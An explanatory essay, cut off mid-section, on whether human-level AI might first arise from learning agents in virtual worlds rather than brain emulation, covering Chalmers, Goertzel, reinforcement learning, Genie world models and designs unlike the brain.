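# Virtual Worlds as a Route to Human-Level AI, and the Case for Designs Unlike the Human Brain

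## The claim and the terms it uses

Some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that the first artificial minds to match human ones may form inside simulated environments, and that such minds need not work like human brains. On this view, engineers could build them without understanding or copying the brain. They would write a program that can learn, give it something like a body in a virtual world, and let it act there until it could do what people can do. A virtual world here is any environment running on a computer that an agent can observe and change by acting. An agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and is affected by the results.

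The main rival is whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce how that brain behaves. If emulation succeeded before other approaches, the first human-level AI would be a working copy of a particular person.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined human-level AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. For his argument, he measured intelligence by behaviour alone and treated whether the system is conscious, or really understands anything, as a separate question. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011) uses a more practical test from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, which is whether machines could do most of the work that people do for pay. The two tests can give different results, since a program might handle most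 office work but struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen where an average adult would manage. It is therefore best to define human-level AI broadly, as AI that performs at least as well as an average person across the range of mental tasks.

### Two proposals, from 2007 and 2010

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early version of the proposal in a 2007 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He was responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected researchers to scan human brains, build emulations, study them, and then design an AI that can improve itself. Goertzel instead proposed connecting learning programs to characters in an online world such as Second Life, where people meet through on-screen figures called avatars (summarised in Proulx 2007). In his example, talking parrots would each have their own knowledge and habits, an algorithm for learning language and a built-in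 motive to use words correctly, and they would learn from thousands of human visitors. A humanoid baby could learn the same way. These programs would start without the biases that human infants are born with, but would have far more teachers than any infant. Goertzel thought this kind of learning could happen before the emulation of a whole human brain.

In a talk published early that year, Goertzel (2007) had already asked whether brain modelling or computer science would reach general intelligence first. Virtual worlds also appealed to him for practical reasons. They could serve as incubators for young AI systems and, according to the think tank IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), spare developers the constant trouble of physical sensors and motors.

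By 2011, Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, had described a preschool for a robot or a virtual agent, with a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation and chests of balls to throw. The agent would face variants of the tasks psychologists use to measure young children's intelligence. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that programmers should try to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. The group was not sure that a virtual preschool would be enough. They expected a robot body to add significant value because a real preschool is so rich, but they thought much might be possible by pushing the virtual worlds of the day further.

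Chalmers came to the subject from a different question, whether machines that design better machines would set off a runaway growth in intelligence. Along the way he listed four routes to human-level AI:

- **Brain emulation:** simulate a brain neuron by neuron.
- **Artificial evolution:** keep a population of programs, vary them and select the ones that do best.
- **Direct programming:** write the whole mind by hand, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world.
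- **Machine learning:** build an initial system and a learning algorithm that lead to AI once the system meets "the right sort of environment".

He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the other approaches. Virtual worlds are relevant to machine learning and artificial evolution because a learning system needs something to learn from and an evolving population needs an environment to compete in.

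Chalmers also called it entirely possible that research not based on humans would be the first to produce AI more intelligent than any human, a higher bar than human-level AI. This is a weaker claim than calling it likely. His "human-based" category included enhanced living brains as well as emulated ones. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later answer to critics, went a little further. One critic had objected that nobody could design a superior mind without a complete theory of human psychology. Chalmers replied that evolution and machine learning could take a route quite different from that of human intelligence, so people using those methods would not need such a theory.

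Chalmers's best-known remark about virtual worlds is advice, though readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. He recommended building AI in virtual worlds because a system confined to one cannot act directly on ours. In the same list of maxims, he said human-based AI should come first, if possible. So he hoped for emulation or enhancement, and wanted the simulated environment as a precaution in case neither came first. Goertzel was making a prediction, though a hedged one. Evidence for Chalmers's advice does little to support that prediction. A simulated world may be a safer place to develop AI, but that is no reason to expect the first human-level AI to appear there, and Chalmers noted that some safety constraints could slow AI down.

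### Learning from reward and learning from records

An agent in a virtual world usually learns by reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) describes as trial and error over many actions, usually in a game or simulator. The agent receives an observation, such as the image on a screen, and chooses an action, such as pressing a button. The world changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Over many repetitions of this loop, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

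Adams and colleagues sketched a test for general intelligence in which an agent would play a wide range of video games, including some its developers had never seen. The agent would get only the picture, the sound and the controls, with no access to the game's code, and would receive the score as a single signal of pleasure or pain. It would have to learn everything else about the game, including its goal, by trial and error.

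Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent cannot simply grab whatever pays best at the next step. The usual target is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose an agent in a simulated forest has three steps left. It can pick berries, for rewards of 5, 1 and 1 as the bush runs out. Or it can spend two steps making a net and catch a fish on the third, for rewards of 0, 0 and 10. With γ at 0.9 the two plans compare as follows:

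- Berries: 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 6.71
- Net: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

The net is the better plan, but with γ at 0.5 the berries are worth 5.75 and the net only 2.5, so an agent that maximises its return will never make a net. The net becomes worth more than the berries when γ rises above about 0.8.

A real agent has to estimate these figures from runs in which it tried one plan or the other. When the fish appears, the training algorithm has to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and in 2011 Adams and colleagues considered it unsolved at any large scale. A virtual world makes the problem easier, since engineers can restart the forest as often as they like and run many copies of it at once. The formula contains nothing about neurons or people, so any design that raises G will do, however little it resembles a brain.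 A human designer still has to decide what earns a reward.

Most current AI systems start instead with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of recorded data, mostly made by people. A language model, for example, predicts the next word in a passage, and the training algorithm corrects it. Further training on expert examples and human preferences usually follows. David Silver, who helped build the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, criticize relying on this method, but they say in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that it gave language models sweeping generality. A model does not act during pretraining, because its guess about the next word doesn't change the text that follows, whereas an agent that picks the berries will find the bush empty. Developers can easily combine the two methods by pretraining a model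 on human text and then training it with reinforcement learning in a virtual world.

### The argument in five premises

Chalmers liked to set out speculative arguments as numbered premises, because an opponent then has to choose which one to deny. The prediction about virtual worlds needs at least these five:

1. Learning or selection can yield human-level competence without copying a brain.
2. A virtual world can be rich enough to produce that competence.
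3. The computing is affordable.
4. What an agent learns there carries over to the tasks that people do.
5. Copying a human brain will take longer.

The traditional support for the first premise is an argument from evolution. In Chalmers's short version, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because any creature that wonders about this must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens almost nowhere. Chalmers still took the evolutionary argument seriously, but after this and other objections he gave it a secondary role and rested his main case for human-level AI on emulation. This change did little to weaken his case, since he only needed some route to work. But emulation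 doesn't support the first premise, which concerns minds that nobody copied from a brain. If the evolutionary argument is shaky, most of the support for that premise has to come from what learning systems have achieved.

Critics who think that intelligence depends on having a body, or on growing up in a culture, will dispute the second premise or the fourth. Chalmers replied to such worries that builders can supply whatever is missing, by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its physical and cultural surroundings along with it. He conceded that simulating the surroundings might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. This answer works, but it moves the difficulty into the third premise. A richer world makes it easier to believe that an agent could learn what people know and use it outside that world, but harder to believe that anyone could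 pay for the computing. The three premises have to hold for the same world, so it must be rich enough for the agent to learn what it needs and simple enough for someone to afford to run.

The fifth premise compares two things that are both changing, so favorable evidence about simulated worlds alone cannot settle it. Chalmers conservatively guessed that emulation could take the rest of this century and two more.

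Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The fifth premise rules out emulation, but two other alternatives to virtual worlds remain. A robot might learn everything in the physical world, or a model might reach human level from recorded human data alone, without ever acting in a world. The second possibility hardly seemed worth listing when Goertzel and Chalmers were writing, but it is now the obvious objection. How much it weakens the argument depends on how much of the AI's learning is supposed to happen in the virtual world.

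### A strong and a weak reading

On the strong reading, the system learns nearly everything from the virtual world. Silver has founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, on a very similar idea. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company, describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a learner with no pretraining and no imitation, in "a world built to teach it". They expect such a system to be able to rediscover language, science and mathematics. An investor's announcement is good evidence of what the company intends, but no evidence that the plan will work. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the company's value at $5 billion in September 2026 and reported that it plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The company's stated goal is superintelligence,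 which is more than the strong reading requires.

Silver wants to leave human data out partly because he regards language models as fundamentally limited by their reliance on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Physics World also reported him telling an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine what humans already know leaves open the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Both points may be right and the strong reading still false. A limit on what human data can teach affects which method reaches human-level AI first only if that limit is below human level, and a method could get there first without answering the deep question. Silver and Sutton wrote that future agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, which leaves some room for human data. Experience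 also doesn't have to come from a simulation.

On the weak reading, a model needs virtual worlds as well as human data to reach human level. It might get its language and general knowledge from pretraining, then learn in simulated worlds how to act, plan and recover from mistakes. Goertzel's parrots are closer to this reading, since they would have learned language from the people who stopped to talk to them. Chalmers's safety advice fits only the strong reading. He wanted builders to keep information about humans out of the virtual world as far as they could, but a model that has read much of the internet already has that information when it enters.

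Both the strong and the weak reading would be false if the first human-level system were a brain emulation or a model trained on human records alone. If that system had instead pretrained on human text and then practised in virtual worlds, the strong reading would be false, but the weak one would not yet be established, because the practice might have been convenient rather than necessary. Finding out would require training the same model without the practice and seeing how capable it became.

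## What a virtual world is and how rich it would need to be

The second premise is that a virtual world can be rich enough to produce human-level competence. Testing this premise requires a definition of a virtual world and some idea of what makes one world richer than another.

### State, rules, observations and actions

A virtual world has a state, which is everything the computer keeps track of, such as where each tree stands and how many berries remain on a bush. Its rules turn the current state and the agent's latest action into the next state. The agent receives observations, which usually reveal only part of the state, and has a fixed set of actions to choose from. With s for the state, a for the action and η (eta) for chance:

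next state = f(s, a, η)

observation = g(s)

In the forest where an agent could pick berries or make a net, f lowers the berry count after each picking and might use η to determine whether a fish swims by. The function g might show only the bushes within ten meters, so the agent would need memory to find its way back to the others.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser definition that does not mention a state. It defines an environment as any system that produces the next observation from the agent's latest action, the history of earlier observations and actions, and possibly chance. Everything except the decision-making part of the agent counts as environment, including the agent's body if it has one. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter likewise have the environment send the reward along with the observations. The looser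 definition is useful because some recent virtual worlds keep no separate record of their state.

A chess server easily meets either definition. Its state is the position on the board plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, and its rules are the rules of chess. The agent sees the whole state and has 20 legal moves at the start. But nobody expects chess to teach an agent to run a kitchen, so the second premise depends almost entirely on how rich the virtual world is.

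A text conversation is harder to classify. If the agent is exchanging messages with another program, the state consists of the transcript and whatever that program stores, and each message changes it. That is a virtual world without physical objects. If a person is typing the replies, the most important part of the environment is a human mind, which does not run on the computer, so the agent is acting on the real world, though only through text. Silver and colleagues allow for such mixtures, since their environments may include people who interact with the agent.

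### Kinds of virtual world

| Kind | Example | Where the rules come from | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built toy world | A maze on a grid | A programmer writes all of them | There is little to learn |
| Game engine | Minecraft | Programmers write general rules for objects | Objects do only what someone coded |
| Physics simulator | A robot arm gripping a cup | Equations for force, friction and contact | There is little to do except move things |
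| World made from a random seed | Levels with a new layout for each run | A program varies the layout within set limits | The layout changes but the rules stay the same |
| World generated by a learned model | Genie 3 and Genie 4 | Patterns the model learned from recorded data | Details drift and sessions are short |
| Software workplace | A web browser or a code repository | The software itself | Nothing in it is physical |

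These kinds overlap. Minecraft is a game engine that also builds each new landscape from a seed, a number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed always gives the same landscape, so researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others. Worlds reserved for testing are called held-out environments, and they help show whether an agent has learned a general skill or only memorized a map.

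The table includes software workplaces because they meet the definition, even though they don't imitate anything. An agent can, for example, observe a repository and change it by editing a file. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed software workplaces as environments for AI agents in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. His examples were operating systems and databases, and he pointed out that experiments with software take relatively little money, effort and expertise. Developers now train AI agents in workplaces of this kind.

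### Worlds generated one frame at a time

A conventional video game stores a description of the scene and draws each picture from it. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, works without such a description. It is a world model, which Google's *Project Genie* defines as a system that simulates how an environment evolves and how actions affect it. The account by Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, comes down to a loop:

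1. A person types a description of a world, such as a drone flight through a canyon in Iceland.
2. The model generates a picture of it.
3. The person, or an AI agent, sends an action such as turning left.
4. The model generates the next picture from the description, the new action and what has happened so far.
5. The new picture joins the history, and the loop returns to step 3.

Genie 3 produces 24 of these pictures, or frames, each second. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) compares the method to that of a large language model, which also generates its output piece by piece. A minute of exploration adds 1,440 frames to the history. If the user walks back to a temple after a minute away, the model has to find the relevant information in that history within a fraction of a second.

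Earlier systems often failed to keep their worlds consistent. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, described Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft that produced a new landscape whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground. This happened because Oasis generated each frame from the previous one, and a picture of blue sky contains no information about the village below. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency an emergent capability, meaning it arose from training without anyone designing it in. Other methods achieve consistency by building an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter say the resulting worlds are much less dynamic.

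Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. According to The Indian Express, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. It also generates sound and speech, and users can change the scene by typing while it runs. Language models now help plan what happens in the scene. According to SMARTmania's article *Genie 4*, Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames, breaks a requested event into steps, checks whether each step happened, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. In a robotics experiment, a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote out the steps of a task and passed them to Genie 4 as captions. Together they simulated a humanoid robot playing checkers.

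Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* acknowledges that visual details and object permanence (things continuing to exist while nobody is looking at them) can still drift. The drift is more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, and when the user moves around the scene. The underlying problem, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter had explained for Genie 3, is that inaccuracies accumulate when a model generates a world frame by frame. A mistake in one frame becomes part of the material for the next.

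An agent could learn the wrong lessons from drift. Suppose it hides food and comes back three minutes later to find that the food, or the hiding place, no longer exists. If this happens often enough, the training algorithm would make the agent less likely to store food, a policy that would be good in the generated world but bad in ours. The world has to stay consistent for as long as the plan takes, so longer sessions alone would not fix this.

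The agent can also do little in these worlds. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested Genie 3 with SIMA, DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, SIMA pursued its goals by sending navigation commands. Text prompts could change the weather or add objects, but the agent did not necessarily make those changes through its own actions. A generated canyon can look far more realistic than Minecraft but give an agent less to learn, because a Minecraft player can at least dig a hole that is still there the next day.

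As a remedy, Google DeepMind, quoted in The Indian Express, has suggested hybrid world models that would combine the structured reasoning of code and language models with the detailed pictures that Genie produces. They could keep a written record that there is food under the third tree and leave only the drawing to the learned model. The developers do not present the technology as mature. In May 2026, before Genie 4, the team said in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* that "Compared to LLMs, we are in 2021", and described human social behavior as a challenge for later. Google DeepMind still lists interactions among several independent agents as an open research problem for Genie 4.

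### Where the agent's mind runs

Chalmers described two ways of putting a mind into a virtual world. A builder could simulate physics in such detail that the agent's brain is part of the simulation, governed by the same physics as everything else in it. Or the builder could give the world simple physics and run each agent as a separate program that exchanges observations and actions with it. Video games usually use the second approach, as did the test of SIMA in Genie 3.

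Simulating the agent's brain as part of the virtual world's physics takes a lot of computation. Chalmers expected an enormous processing load from simulating anything like an entire physical world, and thought that simulating the microphysics of a whole brain would take much more computing power than other forms of AI. The agent's speed and capacity would also depend on the machine that runs its world. But the agent could study its own brain as a physical object and perhaps improve it.

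Running the mind separately takes much less computation, but agents that investigated their own bodies would presumably not find their brains. Chalmers thought they were likely to adopt some form of Cartesian dualism, the view that mind and body are different kinds of thing, and in their world they would be at least partly right. They would also find it harder to improve their own minds, unless the builder gave them special access to the programs that run them. They might build computers inside their world and design AI on those, but the simulated physics would then limit them again.

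This mattered to Chalmers because he was asking whether AI could improve itself rapidly inside a virtual world. It matters less for human-level AI, since people can't rewrite their own neurons either. The second premise therefore needs only the less demanding design. A software workplace could even give the agent the access Chalmers had in mind, since its files might include the agent's own code.

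### The case that a rich world is enough

Silver and colleagues hypothesize that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve a single purpose, which is to maximize an agent's reward in its environment. They give the example of a squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger. It has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. It needs no separate goal for memory or social skill, because without them it would go hungry. In this sense, a world is rich if success in it requires many different abilities, whether it looks realistic or crude.

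Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi. In Go, its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together and discovered new opening sequences. The same method produced different skills in chess. Silver and colleagues argue that richer environments, closer in complexity to the natural world, could yield further abilities and "perhaps ultimately all" of those associated with intelligence.

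But squirrels, their own example, live in the same natural world that produced humans and have not developed science. Silver and colleagues can partly explain this, since they expect different rewards and environments to produce different forms of intelligence, and they accept that an agent's limited capacity restricts what it can do. But then a complex world is not enough, because the builder also needs to know what kind of body, what company and how much capacity to give the agent. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may matter little, because avoiding pain and finding food both call for perception and movement, but squirrels already have those abilities.

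*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that an AI's reward should be a list of numbers rather than a single number, because natural intelligence has several objectives at once and because maximizing a single number would make harmful outcomes much more likely. This may be an important point about how to design an agent, but it is not an objection to virtual worlds, since they can send an agent several numbers as easily as one.

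*Virtual Embodiment* (Kiela and colleagues, 2016) proposes using virtual worlds to teach machines what words mean. Someone learning Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary would find each word explained by other Chinese words. Kiela and colleagues argue that people also connect words to what they see and do, so the best way to teach a machine what it means to bump into a wall is to have it bump into walls. AI systems at the time needed millions of examples to learn very specific tasks, so they chose virtual worlds over physical robots, which they reckoned might need much longer than a human lifetime to develop extensive language skills.

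They also wanted the world to become more complex as the agents improved, because they thought its complexity limited how well any agent could perform. Their scale runs from Type 0 to Type 5. In a Type 0 world, agents perform basic interactions and can read at least part of the true state directly. Type 1 removes that access, Type 2 adds planning and strategy, and Type 3 adds chance and more than one sense. At Type 4, agents have several objectives to balance, and at Type 5 they do all of this together, as animals do in the physical world. Most research in 2016 had not gone beyond Type 1, and the group knew of no video game that supported Type 5.

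Games such as Go suggest that a world with simple rules need not set a low ceiling on an agent's skill. AlphaZero could keep improving because it played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Silver and colleagues note that, from the point of view of one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. A population of learning agents can therefore make a simple world increasingly difficult without any new code. However, they may not make it any broader. Playing Go against better opponents improves an agent's Go, but it won't teach the agent to hold a conversation. Agents would have a reason to develop language or teaching only if their world contained things worth talking about and they benefited from sharing what they knew.

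### Robots and bodies

Etzioni was replying to Brooks, who wanted mobile robots to be the foundation of AI research. Brooks distrusted simplified worlds because their designers had already done much of the difficult work. If a programmer creates a room containing three boxes and gives the agent a list of them, the agent never has to work out that the boxes are there. A robot with a camera has to find them in patches of light and shadow. A researcher who tested agents only in such simple rooms could easily overestimate the agents' progress.

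This is a good criticism of toy worlds, but it applies less to a world that gives the agent only raw images. It hardly applies to software workplaces, where the agent uses the actual browser or database that people use. Errors in simulated physics are a separate problem that affects whether a skill carries over to a real robot.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, one of the critics whom Chalmers answered, made the more general claim that intelligence has to be embodied and embedded in surroundings. Chalmers's reply that builders can supply or simulate a body answers this version of the claim. An agent in a physics simulator can have limbs and drop objects with them. To rule out virtual worlds, a critic would have to show that a simulated body cannot do the job of a physical one, and that the difference affects what the system can do, since that is the test of human-level AI.

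Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values could hold an AI back, since values need a rich environmental context. Chalmers replied that this is no problem for an AI that has such a context. However, providing one may take a long time. In his rough timetable for emulation, Chalmers allowed a century for embodiment and interactions with the environment. A learning program would still need a body and surroundings, even though it doesn't need a scanned brain.

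### Whether suitable worlds are rare

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) asked how many environments would lead a learning system to general intelligence. Under what he called the easy paths hypothesis, many would. Under the hard paths hypothesis, few would, even among complex environments, and most systems would get stuck with narrow skills. Ngo was very uncertain but thought people should take the hard paths hypothesis seriously.

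He explained the difference with a picture common in machine learning, in which every possible version of a neural network is a point on a landscape and the height of the ground shows how badly that version performs. Training moves the network downhill in small steps. The lowest valley may belong to a generally intelligent agent, but training can settle in a nearer valley where the agent is good at one game and nothing else. This exposes a gap in the argument from reward. Silver and colleagues describe the abilities a very successful agent would need, perhaps one trained with algorithms nobody has discovered yet, but they do not show that training would find such an agent.

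Ngo cited chess, Go and StarCraft as evidence. Researchers had expected each game to require more general intelligence than it did, and each time they built an agent that was useful only in that game. Ngo discounted the apparent counterexample of human evolution because of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom raised.

He also imagined giving another animal species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, then keeping its body as it is and letting its brain evolve for about a hundred million years. Ngo expected most species would still not reach advanced mathematics or science. Many are too solitary to benefit much from communication, and others cannot handle complex tools. Humans had large groups, long childhoods, voices and dexterous fingers, among other advantages, and nobody knows which were essential. Ngo thought flexible tool use might be essential,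 and that even the most advanced video games of 2020 were far from supporting it.

In an online discussion of the same question, one commenter argued that building a suitable world would be fairly easy. Minecraft took at most the equivalent of about 25 developers working for ten years, and one person created its core in his spare time over two years. The commenter concluded that a small, capable team with $10 million to $100 million could build a world about as complex as the one our ancestors evolved in. This is a strong reply to the objection that such worlds would take too much labor to write, although running them is a separate expense. It is weaker against Ngo, because a Minecraft player makes a tool by combining materials according to a recipe that the developers wrote, while a child with a stick can dig with it, prop a door open or draw in the sand without anyone having programmed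 those uses.

A reader of Ngo's post suggested letting a learned model supply the complexity. An agent could train inside AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the story, or one day inside a model that predicted video frames. The reader expected the video version to be incredibly expensive but not completely out of the question. Genie 3, a model of this kind, arrived five years later. It removes the need to program every use of a stick, but that helps little if the agent can only move around and can't pick the stick up.

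Another reader denied that environments were holding AI back, arguing that the lack of a good simulator had never been the obstacle in Go and that agents still struggled with existing tasks, including some old Atari games. Ngo replied that the important question was whether better environments would bring researchers closer to general intelligence. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years ahead of their time. He conceded that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for later decades. The question came up again in 2025, when some people expected better training environments to speed up AI progress. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly dismissed that argument and predicted that progress would continue at a fairly steady rate.

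The reply that most affected Ngo was about language. Speaking and understanding speech are each of little use without the other, so there was little reason for either to evolve first. This may help to explain why human intelligence took so long to evolve. An AI that learns from human text does not face this problem. Ngo accepted the point, edited his post, and agreed that GPT-3 had made him think the environment mattered less than he had believed.

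That concession helps the weak reading much more than the strong one, because on the weak reading the model already has language when it enters the virtual world. On the strong reading, the agent starts with no human data and would face the same problem as our ancestors. Its builders could fill the world with fluent speakers for it to learn from, but those speakers would have to be people or, most likely, models trained on human writing.

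## What makes a design unlike the human brain, and why it might arrive sooner

The first premise, that learning or selection can yield human-level competence without copying a brain, depends on what counts as copying. Chalmers sorted AI by its origin. Human-based AI is made by enhancing or emulating a person, and non-human-based AI is designed in any other way. He drew this distinction with values in mind, since a system that began as a person would probably keep that person's basic values. The distinction is less useful for predicting which kind of AI will arrive first, because the non-human category includes both language models, whose knowledge comes almost entirely from people, and agents trained without any human writing.

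It helps to ask separately about a system's architecture, its way of learning, its body and senses, and the source of its knowledge.

### Four ways to differ from a brain

Architecture is the arrangement of a system's parts and the routes that signals take between them. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that can draw directly on every earlier word in a passage as it processes each word. The general idea of many simple connected units came from the brain, but the transformer's wiring was not copied from it. A transformer can consult thousands of words at once, whereas AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, puts human working memory at only four or five items.

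The transformer and the brain may still have something in common. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to linguists who doubt that language models are relevant to their field, cites evidence that details of the transformer are closer than expected to models of human working memory. Engineers may therefore arrive at a brain-like design without copying the brain. The first premise depends only on whether they copied it.

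Language models differ more clearly from brains in how they learn. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared language models with animals. He listed the models' learning algorithm as stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error, and put three question marks for the brain's. He also noted that a language model starts each session from the same fixed settings, while an animal never stops learning. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) adds that current models mostly learn from data others have chosen, and usually begin to act only late in training.

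They also need far more language than a child does. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) puts a young child's intake at a few thousand words a day at most, and compares the training data of the largest models to the greatest public libraries. At 5,000 words a day, a child would hear about 9 million words in five years, roughly as many as in 90 novels.

A system's body and senses can also differ from ours. In a virtual world, builders could give an agent six arms as easily as two. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* describes language models' knowledge as disembodied because it isn't based on sensing and moving. Researchers disagree about whether this holds the models back. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a mind's ideas need some connection to the world, but not necessarily through a body.

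The last difference is where the knowledge comes from. According to *Grounded world models*, people's language grows out of their existing understanding of the world, whereas current AI uses language to learn about everything else. An agent trained from nothing would learn only from its own experience, without a human childhood or human writing to draw on.

From here on, a non-human-like design means one whose architecture or way of learning is not copied from the human brain. A strange body or an unusual education is not enough to make a system non-human-like, since an emulated person in a six-armed body would still have a copied brain.

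### Three hard cases

| System | Architecture | Way of learning | Body and senses | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Not copied | Not copied | No body; some take images and sound | Human records |
| Network wired from a connectome, then retrained | Copied | Not copied | Whatever the builders attach | Its new training |
| Heavily edited emulation | Copied, then changed | Copied, perhaps changed | Simulated or robotic | One person's life, plus the edits |
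| Agent trained from nothing in a virtual world | Usually not copied | Not copied | Simulated | Its own experience |

Language models are hard to classify because they learn from human writing but are otherwise very unlike humans. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, described them as distillations of human documents. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), he explained that developers train them by imitating people, not by evolution, and so start from a different point in the space of intelligences. These models count as evidence for the first premise, which concerns whether engineers can skip scanning and modeling a brain, because their builders did skip it. This holds even though imitating what millions of people have written could be seen as an indirect way of copying brains. The models are not evidence for the strong reading, on which an AI learns nearly everything from the virtual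 world.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Engineers could wire an artificial network according to such a map, then set the strength of each connection by gradient descent. The network would count as non-human-like because its learning method was not copied from the brain. But it would give little support to the first premise, because its wiring was copied. Using a human connectome would also require most of the equipment for emulation. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) described how technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices with microscopes and use software to trace the connections. They would then add models of how the various types of neuron behave. Retraining might replace this last step.

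A brain emulation is easy to edit. AI Impacts' excerpt gives the example of adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or making the neurons there more excitable, and seeing what happens. Chalmers thought that people might have to make changes like these to exceed human intelligence, because past a certain point, making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Enough edits could produce a mind quite unlike any person's, but this would hardly affect which route reached human-level AI first, because the unedited emulation would probably have reached that level already.

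This case is harder when the emulation needs the edits to work at all. Bostrom expected that a crude emulation, a "distorted human-ish mind", would come before an accurate one. Suppose engineers replaced its broken parts with trained networks until it could do a job. Calling the result human-based makes sense if most of its competence came from the scanned brain, but would be close to arbitrary if most came from the trained networks.

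### The space of possible minds

The broadest argument that a design unlike the human brain might arrive sooner is that the brain is only one of many designs that could reach human-level intelligence. Engineers who will accept any design that works should therefore find one of the others first.

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treated minds as software and concluded that there are infinitely many. Yampolskiy traced the idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman on the structure of the space of possible minds. Karpathy described all animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in this space. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk that sets out the usual case for superintelligence premise by premise, makes the related point that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. It gives the example of the cheetah, which evolved for speed, though engineers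 long ago built faster machines.

Even if all this is true, it doesn't show how near the closest alternative is, because suitable minds could be extremely numerous and still be impossible to find. A program is a string of bits, and there are 2ⁿ different strings of length n. Suppose that only one program in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has human-level intelligence. Among programs a trillion bits long, 2 to the power of 999,999,999,000 would still qualify. But someone who drew programs at random would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts to find one, or roughly 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

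A commenter on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, made much the same objection. The commenter wrote that the number of possible AIs may be practically boundless, but the ones that matter are those a human civilization could discover in the near term.

But researchers do not draw programs at random. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no choices separate a useless program from a good one. If the program's score improves only when every choice is right, a researcher has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to search. If each correct choice improves the score a little by itself, 1,000 tests are enough. Gradient descent needs a problem of this second kind, in which small changes bring small improvements.

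The size of the space doesn't show whether human-level intelligence is such a problem. Bostrom warned that artificial evolution tends to wander endlessly or get stuck unless programmers find a good way to encode the candidates. Chalmers was more hopeful, because he thought that a space with so many dimensions offers many ways to improve a design, and that designers can also spot a promising region some distance away and jump straight to it. He was discussing how to get beyond human intelligence, but the same reasoning would apply to reaching it. The best evidence for his view is that researchers have repeatedly trained useful networks with billions of adjustable numbers. That evidence is about training, and would be just as encouraging if the space of minds were much smaller.

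### Airplanes and birds

People who expect a non-human-like design to come first often point to flight. Their argument has three premises:

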